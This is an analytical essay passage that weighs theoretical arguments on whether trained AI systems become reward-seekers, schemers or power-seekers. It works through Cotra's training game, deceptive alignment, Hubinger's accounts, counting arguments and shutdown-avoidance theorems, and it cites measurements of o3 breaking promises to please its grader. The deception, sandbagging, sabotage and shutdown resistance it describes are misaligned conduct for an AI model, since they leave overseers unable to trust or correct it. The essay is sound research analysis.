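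Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Avoidance is plausible if reward and task nearly always agree and differ only in a few extreme situations, such as when the AI could seize control of its reward. It is much less plausible if they differ slightly in almost every situation. An AI that learns from human ratings, for instance, can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action people will rate most highly, so it would have to avoid nearly all of its training. Byrnes agreed that this matters, other things being equal, but noted that regularization could still favor a policy that gets slightly less reward.

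Incomplete exploration is a good objection to predictions about rare ways of tampering with reward, but a weak one to predictions about pleasing a rater. A small, constant gap in reward affects a real training run only if training amplifies it fast enough.

### How long a small advantage takes

Suppose reward-seeking starts with a probability p of one in a million and earns 0.01 more per episode than the alternative. If its log-odds grow by 0.01 at every step, they have to rise from about −13.8 to 0 for reward-seeking to reach half of all episodes. That takes

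ln(999,999)/0.01 ≈ 1,382 steps.

This is how the exact natural policy gradient behaves with a learning rate of 1. Under ordinary policy gradient, the change is also proportional to how often the pattern occurs, as in the toy model of reward-seeking. The log-odds then grow by only

0.01 · p(1 − p)

per step. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 0.01 per step, and it has to fall from a million to 2. That takes about 100 million steps. After the first 50 million, the probability has only doubled, to two in a million. After 99 million, it is still one in 10,000.

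The starting probability matters far more in the second case:

| Starting probability | Steps to one half if log-odds grow by 0.01 | Steps to one half if growth also depends on p |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,400 | 100 million |
| 1% | 460 | 11,000 |
| 30% | 85 | 360 |

Both rules make reward-seeking certain in the limit, so the difference between them doesn't affect arguments about unlimited steps, but it does affect predictions about real systems. Someone who says that training "will find" any strategy with a consistent advantage may be picturing something like the middle column, while the algorithm behaves more like the last column.

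These figures also assume that every step uses the exact average reward. An algorithm that learns from samples must first sample the pattern. At the starting probability of one in a million, the chance that the pattern appears at least once in 1,382 episodes is about 0.14%. The reward is also noisy. If it varies by about 0.5 from one episode to the next, the average advantage of 0.01 equals its standard error only after (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 occurrences, which would take 2.5 billion episodes at that probability.

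In Denison and colleagues' experiment, models modified their own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, which Turner treats as evidence that trained systems don't primarily pursue reward. But training had never rewarded the modification, so the rate is better evidence of where further training would start than of what it would produce. If later training gave an extra reward of 1 for the modification, ordinary policy gradient with exact averages would lead models to make it in half of trials after about 4,100 steps. A larger extra reward would reduce the number of steps.

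### The training game

The most detailed account of how a lasting gap could arise concerns human ratings. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with rewards from human judgments and automatic scores. It becomes good at planning and comes to understand its own training, including the psychology of its raters. The company takes only basic precautions, such as penalizing bad behaviour it notices.

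Cotra argues that such training would lead Alex to "play the training game". Alex would make its behaviour look as good as possible to its raters, and would knowingly go against their intentions whenever that brought more reward. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by sharing it. Modern raters have blind spots too, and may reward flattery, agreement with their politics, or quick fixes that cause problems later.

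Cotra uses "incentivized" to mean only that playing the training game earns more reward than other patterns of behaviour. Cotra also believes that training would find this pattern, and defends that claim with separate arguments.

As with the faulty answer key, the model can exploit only errors that it can predict. Suppose raters make a predictable error in 1% of episodes, and Alex gets a reward of 1 for going along with it and 0 for being honest. Playing the training game then yields 0.01 more reward per episode on average.

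The errors also have to persist. Suppose the company keeps correcting them, so that the advantage starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 63% every 1,000 steps. Even if the log-odds grow by the full advantage at every step, they increase by only 10 in total, and a pattern that starts at one in a million never exceeds about 2.2%. Under ordinary policy gradient, its probability hardly changes. Cotra would reply that even with better raters and more checks, Alex would learn to exploit whatever errors remain. This is plausible if Alex knows more than its raters, but the argument still depends on how fast the number of steps grows relative to how fast people fix errors.

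Cotra's argument still works if Alex misses many opportunities, as long as Alex earns more reward on average than an honest system would. The argument also works with finite training. If playing the training game starts at 1% with an advantage of 0.01, about 11,000 exact steps are enough. So the argument doesn't fail just because real networks don't reach a global optimum.

Cotra points out that if no situation in training rewards dishonesty, honesty can at best get as much reward as playing the training game. Cotra still considers the training game more likely in that case but doesn't defend this in the essay. So without a lasting gap in reward between the two, the argument shows only that good behaviour in training doesn't establish honesty.

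An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures* discusses whether training could favor an honest policy even though it earns less reward, for example because telling the truth might be simpler than maintaining one set of beliefs and presenting another. Cotra allows that this could matter if the honest policy earned almost as much, but expects a significant difference because raters have large blind spots. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on the size of that difference, which the essay doesn't estimate.

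Alex might also develop a lasting aversion to clever tricks early in training, when it is still clumsy and raters would catch and punish its attempts to cheat. Cotra doubts that this aversion would withstand consistent and significant rewards for deception. Going by the table, though, it could last a long time, because if early punishment makes deception extremely rare, ordinary policy gradient has very few instances to reinforce, even if each one would be rewarded. But Cotra also points out that Alex understands reward before reinforcement learning begins and may adopt the strategy of maximizing it almost immediately. In that case, the starting probability of deception isn't tiny, and Alex has little time to develop the aversion.

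Cotra describes evidence that could change this view. Researchers would show that a model has a capability, such as recognizing red, and then design rewards that favor using it. They would then correctly predict many specific failures, such as the model approaching purple objects instead. Nobody has done this on the scale Cotra asks for. The mouse that kept going to the corner, although seeking the cheese would have earned more reward, is a partial example. But it began without knowledge of cheese or reward, so the result may not carry over to language models.

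A gap in the ratings doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over habits that also please raters. A model could flatter, agree and hide bad news without ever thinking about reward, and still get the extra 0.01. Cotra answers that when a model keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, asking how to maximize reward in this episode works better than following old habits, and the advantage grows with the number of such situations. As in the toy model, this argument depends on adding environments rather than training for more steps in the same ones. Turner accepted in 2022 that a broad curriculum could reinforce reward-directed thinking across many tasks while reinforcing each narrow habit in only a few, but added that such a curriculum selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves.

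In an exchange with Ngo, one defender of Cotra's argument conceded that pursuing reward may not do much better than a collection of heuristics. The defender wrote that, in that case, one can't strongly predict that training will favor reward-seeking without either making very uncertain claims about details or "taking the limit". Ngo thought policies might eventually converge on reward, but perhaps only after superhuman systems had made the question irrelevant. They disagreed more about how soon a real system would resemble the limit than about the limit itself.

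### Measurements during a training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on that question. The researchers applied their test with invented documents to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. One copy learned from the documents that its grader rewards completing the task, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

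A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

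These results, which come from a finite run of a large model, fit the predictions of Christiano and Cotra better than the view that reward remains a minor influence. They also suggest that the starting probability of reward-seeking isn't always as low as one in a million. On evaluations designed to elicit it, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. From that frequency, an advantage of 0.01 would take only a few hundred exact steps to bring the reasoning to half of transcripts. But the 30 to 32% figure comes from a model already in reinforcement learning and from tasks chosen to elicit the reasoning, so it can't serve as a general estimate of the starting probability.

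Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers systems that want reward for its own sake and systems that want it as a means to something else. Turner's standard is different because it concerns whether a system prefers reward without the task, and a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work is still doing the task. The measurements are therefore compatible with Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system with that preference. An attempt to find a similar shift in Olmo 3 failed, so the trend seen in o3 may not appear in every training run.

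## Checking the arguments about hidden goals and power-seeking

A schemer has a goal that training never rewarded, and it behaves well throughout training. Anyone arguing that training will produce a schemer has to explain where the goal comes from and why the good behaviour stops later. The two explanations can depend on different limits, so the checklist applies to each separately.

### Deceptive alignment

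The best-known version comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). It concerns mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for actions that serve an objective of their own. The base objective is the one used to score the system during training. A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if its own objective differs from the base objective and it pursues the base objective only to avoid being changed.

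In the paper's example, a robot moves on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes and three after training. If the robot goes to B during training, the next update makes it aim for A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times.

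This strategy makes sense only if the robot cares about what happens after its parameters change, knows that training selects for some objective and roughly which one, and expects the threat of modification to end. A robot that cared only about the current episode, for instance, would go to B at once. More training steps or more data don't guarantee any of these conditions. According to the paper, it is unclear when training would favor objectives that extend past an update. The paper suggests that the most plausible case is training on tasks that require planning across episodes.

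The part of the argument about "training on a diverse set of tasks" uses a limit. A system that pursues its own objective alongside the base objective loses some reward, so this mixture should be unstable, according to the paper. If behaviour converges to what is optimal for the base objective, three outcomes remain. The system may adopt the base objective as its own, aim at whatever the base objective turns out to be, or keep a different objective and behave well as a means to it. All three are optimal in training, so the limit doesn't determine which one results.

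The paper's reasons for expecting deception concern what happens before training reaches the limit. A system might learn about the base objective from its inputs faster than small gradient steps can change its own objective. Once its behaviour is perfect, training has almost nothing left to correct, so the objective stays as it is. But a deceptive system has to use computation to look for chances to defect, which could reduce its reward.

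The argument also depends on training having left out some situations, since an exactly optimal system would never defect where training penalized defection. The system must be capable enough to recognize when it is in one of those situations. The paper lists possible signs, such as the system's memory being longer than any in training, or the appearance of the factors of a number that nobody could factor at the time of training.

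A robot that can't recognize the end of training might still gamble. Suppose it goes to B with the same probability p in every episode, and a single visit to B during training permanently changes its objective. With n training episodes and m later ones, it can expect to reach B

1 + (1 − p)^n · (mp − 1)

times. This is highest at p = (m + n)/(m(n + 1)). In the paper's example that is 5/9, or about 0.56, although the paper itself gives 0.61. With 1,000 training episodes and a million later ones, the best p is 0.1%, and the robot gets through training without visiting B about 37% of the time.

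That chance remains about 37% if deployment grows without limit while training stays at 1,000 episodes, but it falls to zero if training grows without limit while deployment stays at a million. "Enough training" therefore removes the gambling robot only if training grows faster than deployment. Ordinary gradient steps would also take more than one visit to change the objective, so the robot's odds would be better than these.

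### Hubinger's two accounts of training

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes "the limit of adversarial training", in which developers keep adding hard cases, such as levels with the coin moved, until only a system that fully understands what they want can do well. All three outcomes from the 2019 paper remain possible in this limit.

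This limit falls short of full coverage. Hubinger counts as training the whole period before the system can take a catastrophic action that feedback would come too late to correct. Deployment starts once such actions become possible, so by definition the training data contain none of them. Aligned and deceptive systems behave identically until then, and the outcome depends on how training selects between them. Hubinger considers two possibilities.

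With high path dependence, similar training runs can lead to very different systems. As evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after further training on the same data. When path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how much each small change improves performance along the way.

A system starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as heading for the right-hand side of a game level. To give it exactly the goal its developers intend, gradient descent would have to perfect these substitutes before the system understood its own training. Hubinger finds this unlikely, because each refinement brings less improvement than the last. Gradient descent could instead make the system aim at whatever its developers intend, but it would have to specify "whatever they intend" correctly, and every slightly wrong version would fail in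 some hard case. Hubinger argues that the path to a deceptive system is shorter, because the rough goals only have to become long-term goals. The system then works out for itself that performing well in training serves them.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a serious objection to this last step. Gradient descent must make the change through tiny updates that each improve the reward, and a goal that is only slightly more long-term might bring no improvement. Carlsmith doesn't consider the objection decisive, because people have had similar, mistaken intuitions that eyes couldn't evolve. A long-term goal that appears before the system understands its training is also at a disadvantage, because training penalizes it whenever it leads the system to give up reward.

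The high-path-dependence account depends on a finite run that goes through certain stages in a certain order. Unlimited steps might even weaken the account. Hubinger expects the system's goals to stop changing once it behaves perfectly, "except for regularization updates". In an endless run that exception could matter a great deal, because weight decay keeps changing the weights after the reward no longer does. In the grokking experiments, such slow drift sometimes replaced what the network had learned first.

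With low path dependence, all runs end at roughly the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, citing grokking and work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing parameters at random and keeping those that perform well. Under this account, training favors deception because a deceptive system can have any long-term goal, and "make paperclips" takes less information to specify than everything its developers want.

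A bias towards fast computation would make training less likely to produce deceptive systems, but Hubinger expects this bias to be weak in competitive systems. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

This account assumes that training runs long enough for its early stages not to matter, and that it favors simplicity in the sense Hubinger assumes. Grokking is weak support for the account, since how long the delay before generalization lasts and what the model ends up learning depend on the dataset, the optimizer and the weight decay. Carlsmith also doubts that deception makes a model much simpler. Any capable system has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail, so a schemer is simpler only in how its goal refers to them. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs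 the advantage of its simpler goal.

Hubinger presents the two accounts as ends of a continuum and expects real systems to be messier than either. But the accounts assume different things about training, so evidence for one is often evidence against the other, and a reader can't treat them as two independent reasons to expect deception.

### How much data would outweigh simplicity

Hubinger measures the advantage of deceptive systems in bits and doesn't know whether it is closer to 10 or 10,000. Suppose training acted like a Bayesian learner that considers a system twice as likely for every bit simpler it is. A schemer 10 bits simpler than an honest system would then be 1,024 times as likely before the learner saw any data.

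If the two have exactly the same loss on every training example, that ratio never changes, even with infinite data. If the schemer's logarithmic loss is instead higher by 0.000001 on average, each example multiplies its odds by an average factor of e^(−0.000001), and about 7 million examples cancel its 10-bit advantage. Canceling a 10,000-bit advantage would take about 7 billion examples. So in the limit of infinite data, simplicity decides the outcome only if the schemer's average training loss is no higher than the other model's.

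Carlsmith is especially worried about schemers that deliberately underperform on tasks their developers can check, or that sabotage safety research before they are able to take over. These schemers usually get less reward than they could, while a patient schemer that waits until it is sure of success loses nothing except perhaps some computation. How much underperformance can survive training depends on slack, Carlsmith's term for the room training leaves for slightly suboptimal behaviour. The global-optimum idealization has no slack, so it excludes schemers that sacrifice reward in training but not patient ones.

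### What a counting argument counts

Hubinger also presents the simplicity argument as a counting argument. There is only one way to want exactly what the developers want, but a system could scheme in pursuit of almost any goal. The general form, given in the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from the space will probably be an X.

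Carlsmith reasons similarly, but more cautiously. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, while only much more specific goals would produce good performance without it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. This estimate also accounts for training pressures that work against schemers.

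Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that an argument of the same form would predict that neural networks only memorize, because most functions that fit the training data give wrong answers elsewhere.

The division table modulo 97 shows how badly such a prediction can fail. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each of the other 4,656 entries could be any of 97 numbers, so there are 97^4656, or about 10^9250, ways to complete the table, only one of which is division. Yet the network eventually got nearly all the missing entries right.

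Hubinger agreed that one can't count functions, but said his argument had always been about parameter settings or a simplicity prior over programs. Counting parameter settings is more defensible. If two functions fit the data and 99.9% of the fitting parameter settings compute one of them, a random draw from those settings will almost always produce that one, even though counting functions would weight the two equally. Mingard and colleagues' findings suggest that gradient descent behaves somewhat like such a draw.

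However, nobody knows what share of the fitting parameter settings would produce schemers. Turner argued in a 2024 essay that a method for estimating such shares would probably be a fundamental contribution to deep learning theory. Turner also considered a prior over programs even less relevant than a count of functions, because counting functions has at least some connection to neural networks.

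Another problem with counting goals is that their number depends on how finely we divide them. Listing a thousand colors of paperclip turns "make paperclips" into a thousand goals without changing any network. The count would be predictive if training picked goals at random from a fixed list, but none of the idealizations implies that it does. Brown and Young's colored-shape agents are evidence against random selection, since a single ranking of objects predicted most of the choices that training had left open.

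A count of parameter settings matters most under low path dependence, when schemers and honest systems have exactly equal loss.

Turner wrote that without the counting argument the probability of scheming "plummets". One commenter objected that this follows only for people who had based their estimate on that argument, and said their own came mostly from the intuition that scheming would help with a large class of goals. Turner's essay covered only models that learn to predict text and then receive a small amount of training on human feedback. Asked about very long reinforcement learning on rich tasks with rewards for outcomes, Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea" but doubted that it would lead to disaster by default. Another commenter doubted that the leading models' training was still "light" even then.

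### Why optimal policies tend to seek power

A different argument starts from what is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by the best reward an agent could get from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a hallway that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. Shutdown and each room give a fixed reward per step, and the agent cares only about long-run reward. If we assign any ten different rewards to these ten final states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the assignments, and the optimal policy enters the hallway in the rest. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected reward per step is 0.5 for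 shutdown and 0.9 for the best room.

The theorem generalizes this. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, plus some more, then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to rearrangements like those above. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure. The conclusion depends on the agent being patient, but not on any human-like drive for power. An agent that cares only about its next reward would choose shutdown for about half of the random reward functions.

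The theorem uses the global-optimum idealization, and its conclusion is about a collection of reward functions, so it doesn't predict what is optimal for a particular one. If the only reward is for shutting down, the optimal policy shuts down. Developers also don't choose a reward function by randomly permuting its values. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for future work. They also assumed that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals, and noted that this is only sometimes roughly true, as when an agent is rewarded for winning at chess.

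Ngo objected to this use of optimal policies in an early exchange with Turner. He argued that an optimal policy for any environment like the real world would need infinite computation, while a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck in a local optimum without ever developing goals. Turner answered that physicists learn from simplified models, such as spherical cows, before they build realistic ones. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. Turner later added a note conceding the point and calling his failure to listen "a serious error".

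In the 2024 essay, Turner went further and described both of his papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. In the later note on the exchange with Ngo, Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with an internal utility function, which may differ from the training reward.

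Showing that a system won't be optimal doesn't show that it will be safe. In a discussion of Turner's essay on reward, a reviewer argued that if an AI would be unsafe even when training works perfectly, flaws in training are very unlikely to make it safe while leaving it capable. The reviewer compared relying on such flaws to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations leave out some errors. Byrnes partly agreed. He thought a suboptimal policy could be better than the optimal one, for example if an agent never tries hacking its own memory and so never learns to want to. But he thought nobody should assume such luck without a specific argument. The reviewer answered that avoiding one failure doesn't select for the outcome people want.

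This seems to be the right conclusion to draw from Turner's concession. That real systems fall short of the optimum removes a reason to predict that they will seek power, but a prediction that they will be safe still needs its own support.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already removed the assumption of optimality. They showed that a decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. Many procedures that are far from optimal meet this condition. But the conclusion is still about most settings, so using it to predict what a trained system will do requires a reason to think that training produces a typical setting.

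### Power-seeking in trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to supply that reason in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. In the coin game, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely.

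The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or continue. It gets the reward for shutdown once, but it can return to some other states and get their reward many times. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, its reward for shutdown must therefore be higher than its reward for any of these repeatable states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of them produces a new goal under which the agent does better by continuing. The new goal is still training-compatible, because the swap affects only states that never appeared in training.

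With n repeatable states, each goal that favors shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favor continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor continuing. With nine such states, at least 90% do.

A state counts towards n only if the agent's discount factor γ is high enough. If the agent takes 100 steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^99/(1 − γ). This must be above 1 for the state to count, so γ must be more than about 0.97. As γ approaches 1, every repeatable state that the agent can reach eventually counts.

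Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold. Besides learning a randomly chosen goal and being patient, the agent must have finitely many states and actions, and no reward can be negative. The agent must also be unable to get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. This condition is strong, because a deployed robot or language model will usually meet some familiar situations again.

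The conclusion depends most on the goal being chosen at random. Suppose exactly 90% of goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but training is 20 times as likely to produce any given goal from the other 10% as any given goal from the 90%. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then 9/(9 + 20), or about 31%. The 90% is a share of goals, so it can't be used as a probability without evidence about the learning algorithm.

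The result requires a policy that is optimal on the training data and a gap in what that data covers. If developers included shutdown in training, its reward could affect the agent's behaviour there, and the proof would no longer allow the swap. The agent might still refuse shutdown in new situations, but this theorem would give no reason to expect that.

### The arguments and the limits they need

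The table covers these arguments and the earlier ones about what training produces.

| Argument | Limit or idealization it needs | What it leaves unspecified | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorems: trained systems will pursue reward | Unlimited steps, continued exploration, usually separate parameters for each state | Time needed; motive | Shared parameters; local optima; finite runs |
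| *Reward is not the optimization target*: they generally won't | None; early training without thoughts about reward | Which other motive develops | Pretraining that teaches the concept of reward; varied environments |
| Christiano and Cotra: imperfect rewards favor reward-seeking | Many steps with a lasting gap in reward | Size of the gap; starting frequency | Quick correction of errors; habits that earn as much |
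| Mallen and Shlegeris: training selects fitness-seekers, schemers or mixtures of drives | Maximal selection under a stated causal graph | Which of the three wins | Strong path dependence; weak selection |
| *Physics of RL*: varied training favors reward-seeking | A growing number of environments | How far each skill carries over | Local skills that carry over as well |
| Analogy with grokking: one general aim replaces habits | Unlimited steps on fixed data, with suitable regularization | Which general aim | Habits that need smaller parameters |
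| Gwern: model-free training can produce a learner that adapts to get reward | Near-optimal training on changing tasks, with memory | Motive | No reward for the system to observe |
| Advanced systems will behave like AIXI | Bayes-optimal policy | The prior | A narrow training distribution |
| Ring and Orseau: agents will use a delusion box | Bayes-optimal policy that already believes in the box | How the agent discovers the box | Goals about the world instead of observations |
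| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne: advanced agents will tamper with reward | A planner that values information; exact optimality not required | Whether training produces such a planner | Short horizons; no chance to test hypotheses |
| Cohen, Catt and Hutter: every event happens or becomes inaccessible | Strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments | When | Restarts; exploration led by a mentor |
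| Hubinger: infinite data rule out deception | Exact optimum on every input, including deployment | Behaviour on inputs that never occur | Any gap in coverage; near-optimality |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*: deceptive alignment | Optimal behaviour on varied tasks, with a gap in coverage | Which of three optimal outcomes occurs | Objectives that end with the episode; no detectable end to training |
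| *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, high path dependence | Finite training in a particular order, with catastrophic actions missing from the data | Whether small updates can create long-term goals | Good goals that form early; no gain from partial changes |
| *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, low path dependence | Enough steps to reach the simplest solution, with equal loss | How networks measure simplicity | A bias towards speed; any lasting loss from scheming |
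| Counting arguments for scheming | A nearly random draw from equally good solutions | Whether to count functions, parameters or goals | Evidence of how training breaks ties |
| Turner and colleagues: optimal policies tend to seek power | Global optimum, for most reward functions | Which reward function; whether training gets there | Rewards chosen to favor shutdown; impatient agents |
| Turner and Tadepalli: so do retargetable decision-makers | None; most settings of a retargetable procedure | Which setting training produces | Training that favors unusual settings |
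| Krakovna and Kramar: trained agents tend to avoid shutdown | Optimum on the training data, with a gap in coverage and high patience | Why the goal would be a random draw | Shutdown in the training data; a bias towards goals that accept it |
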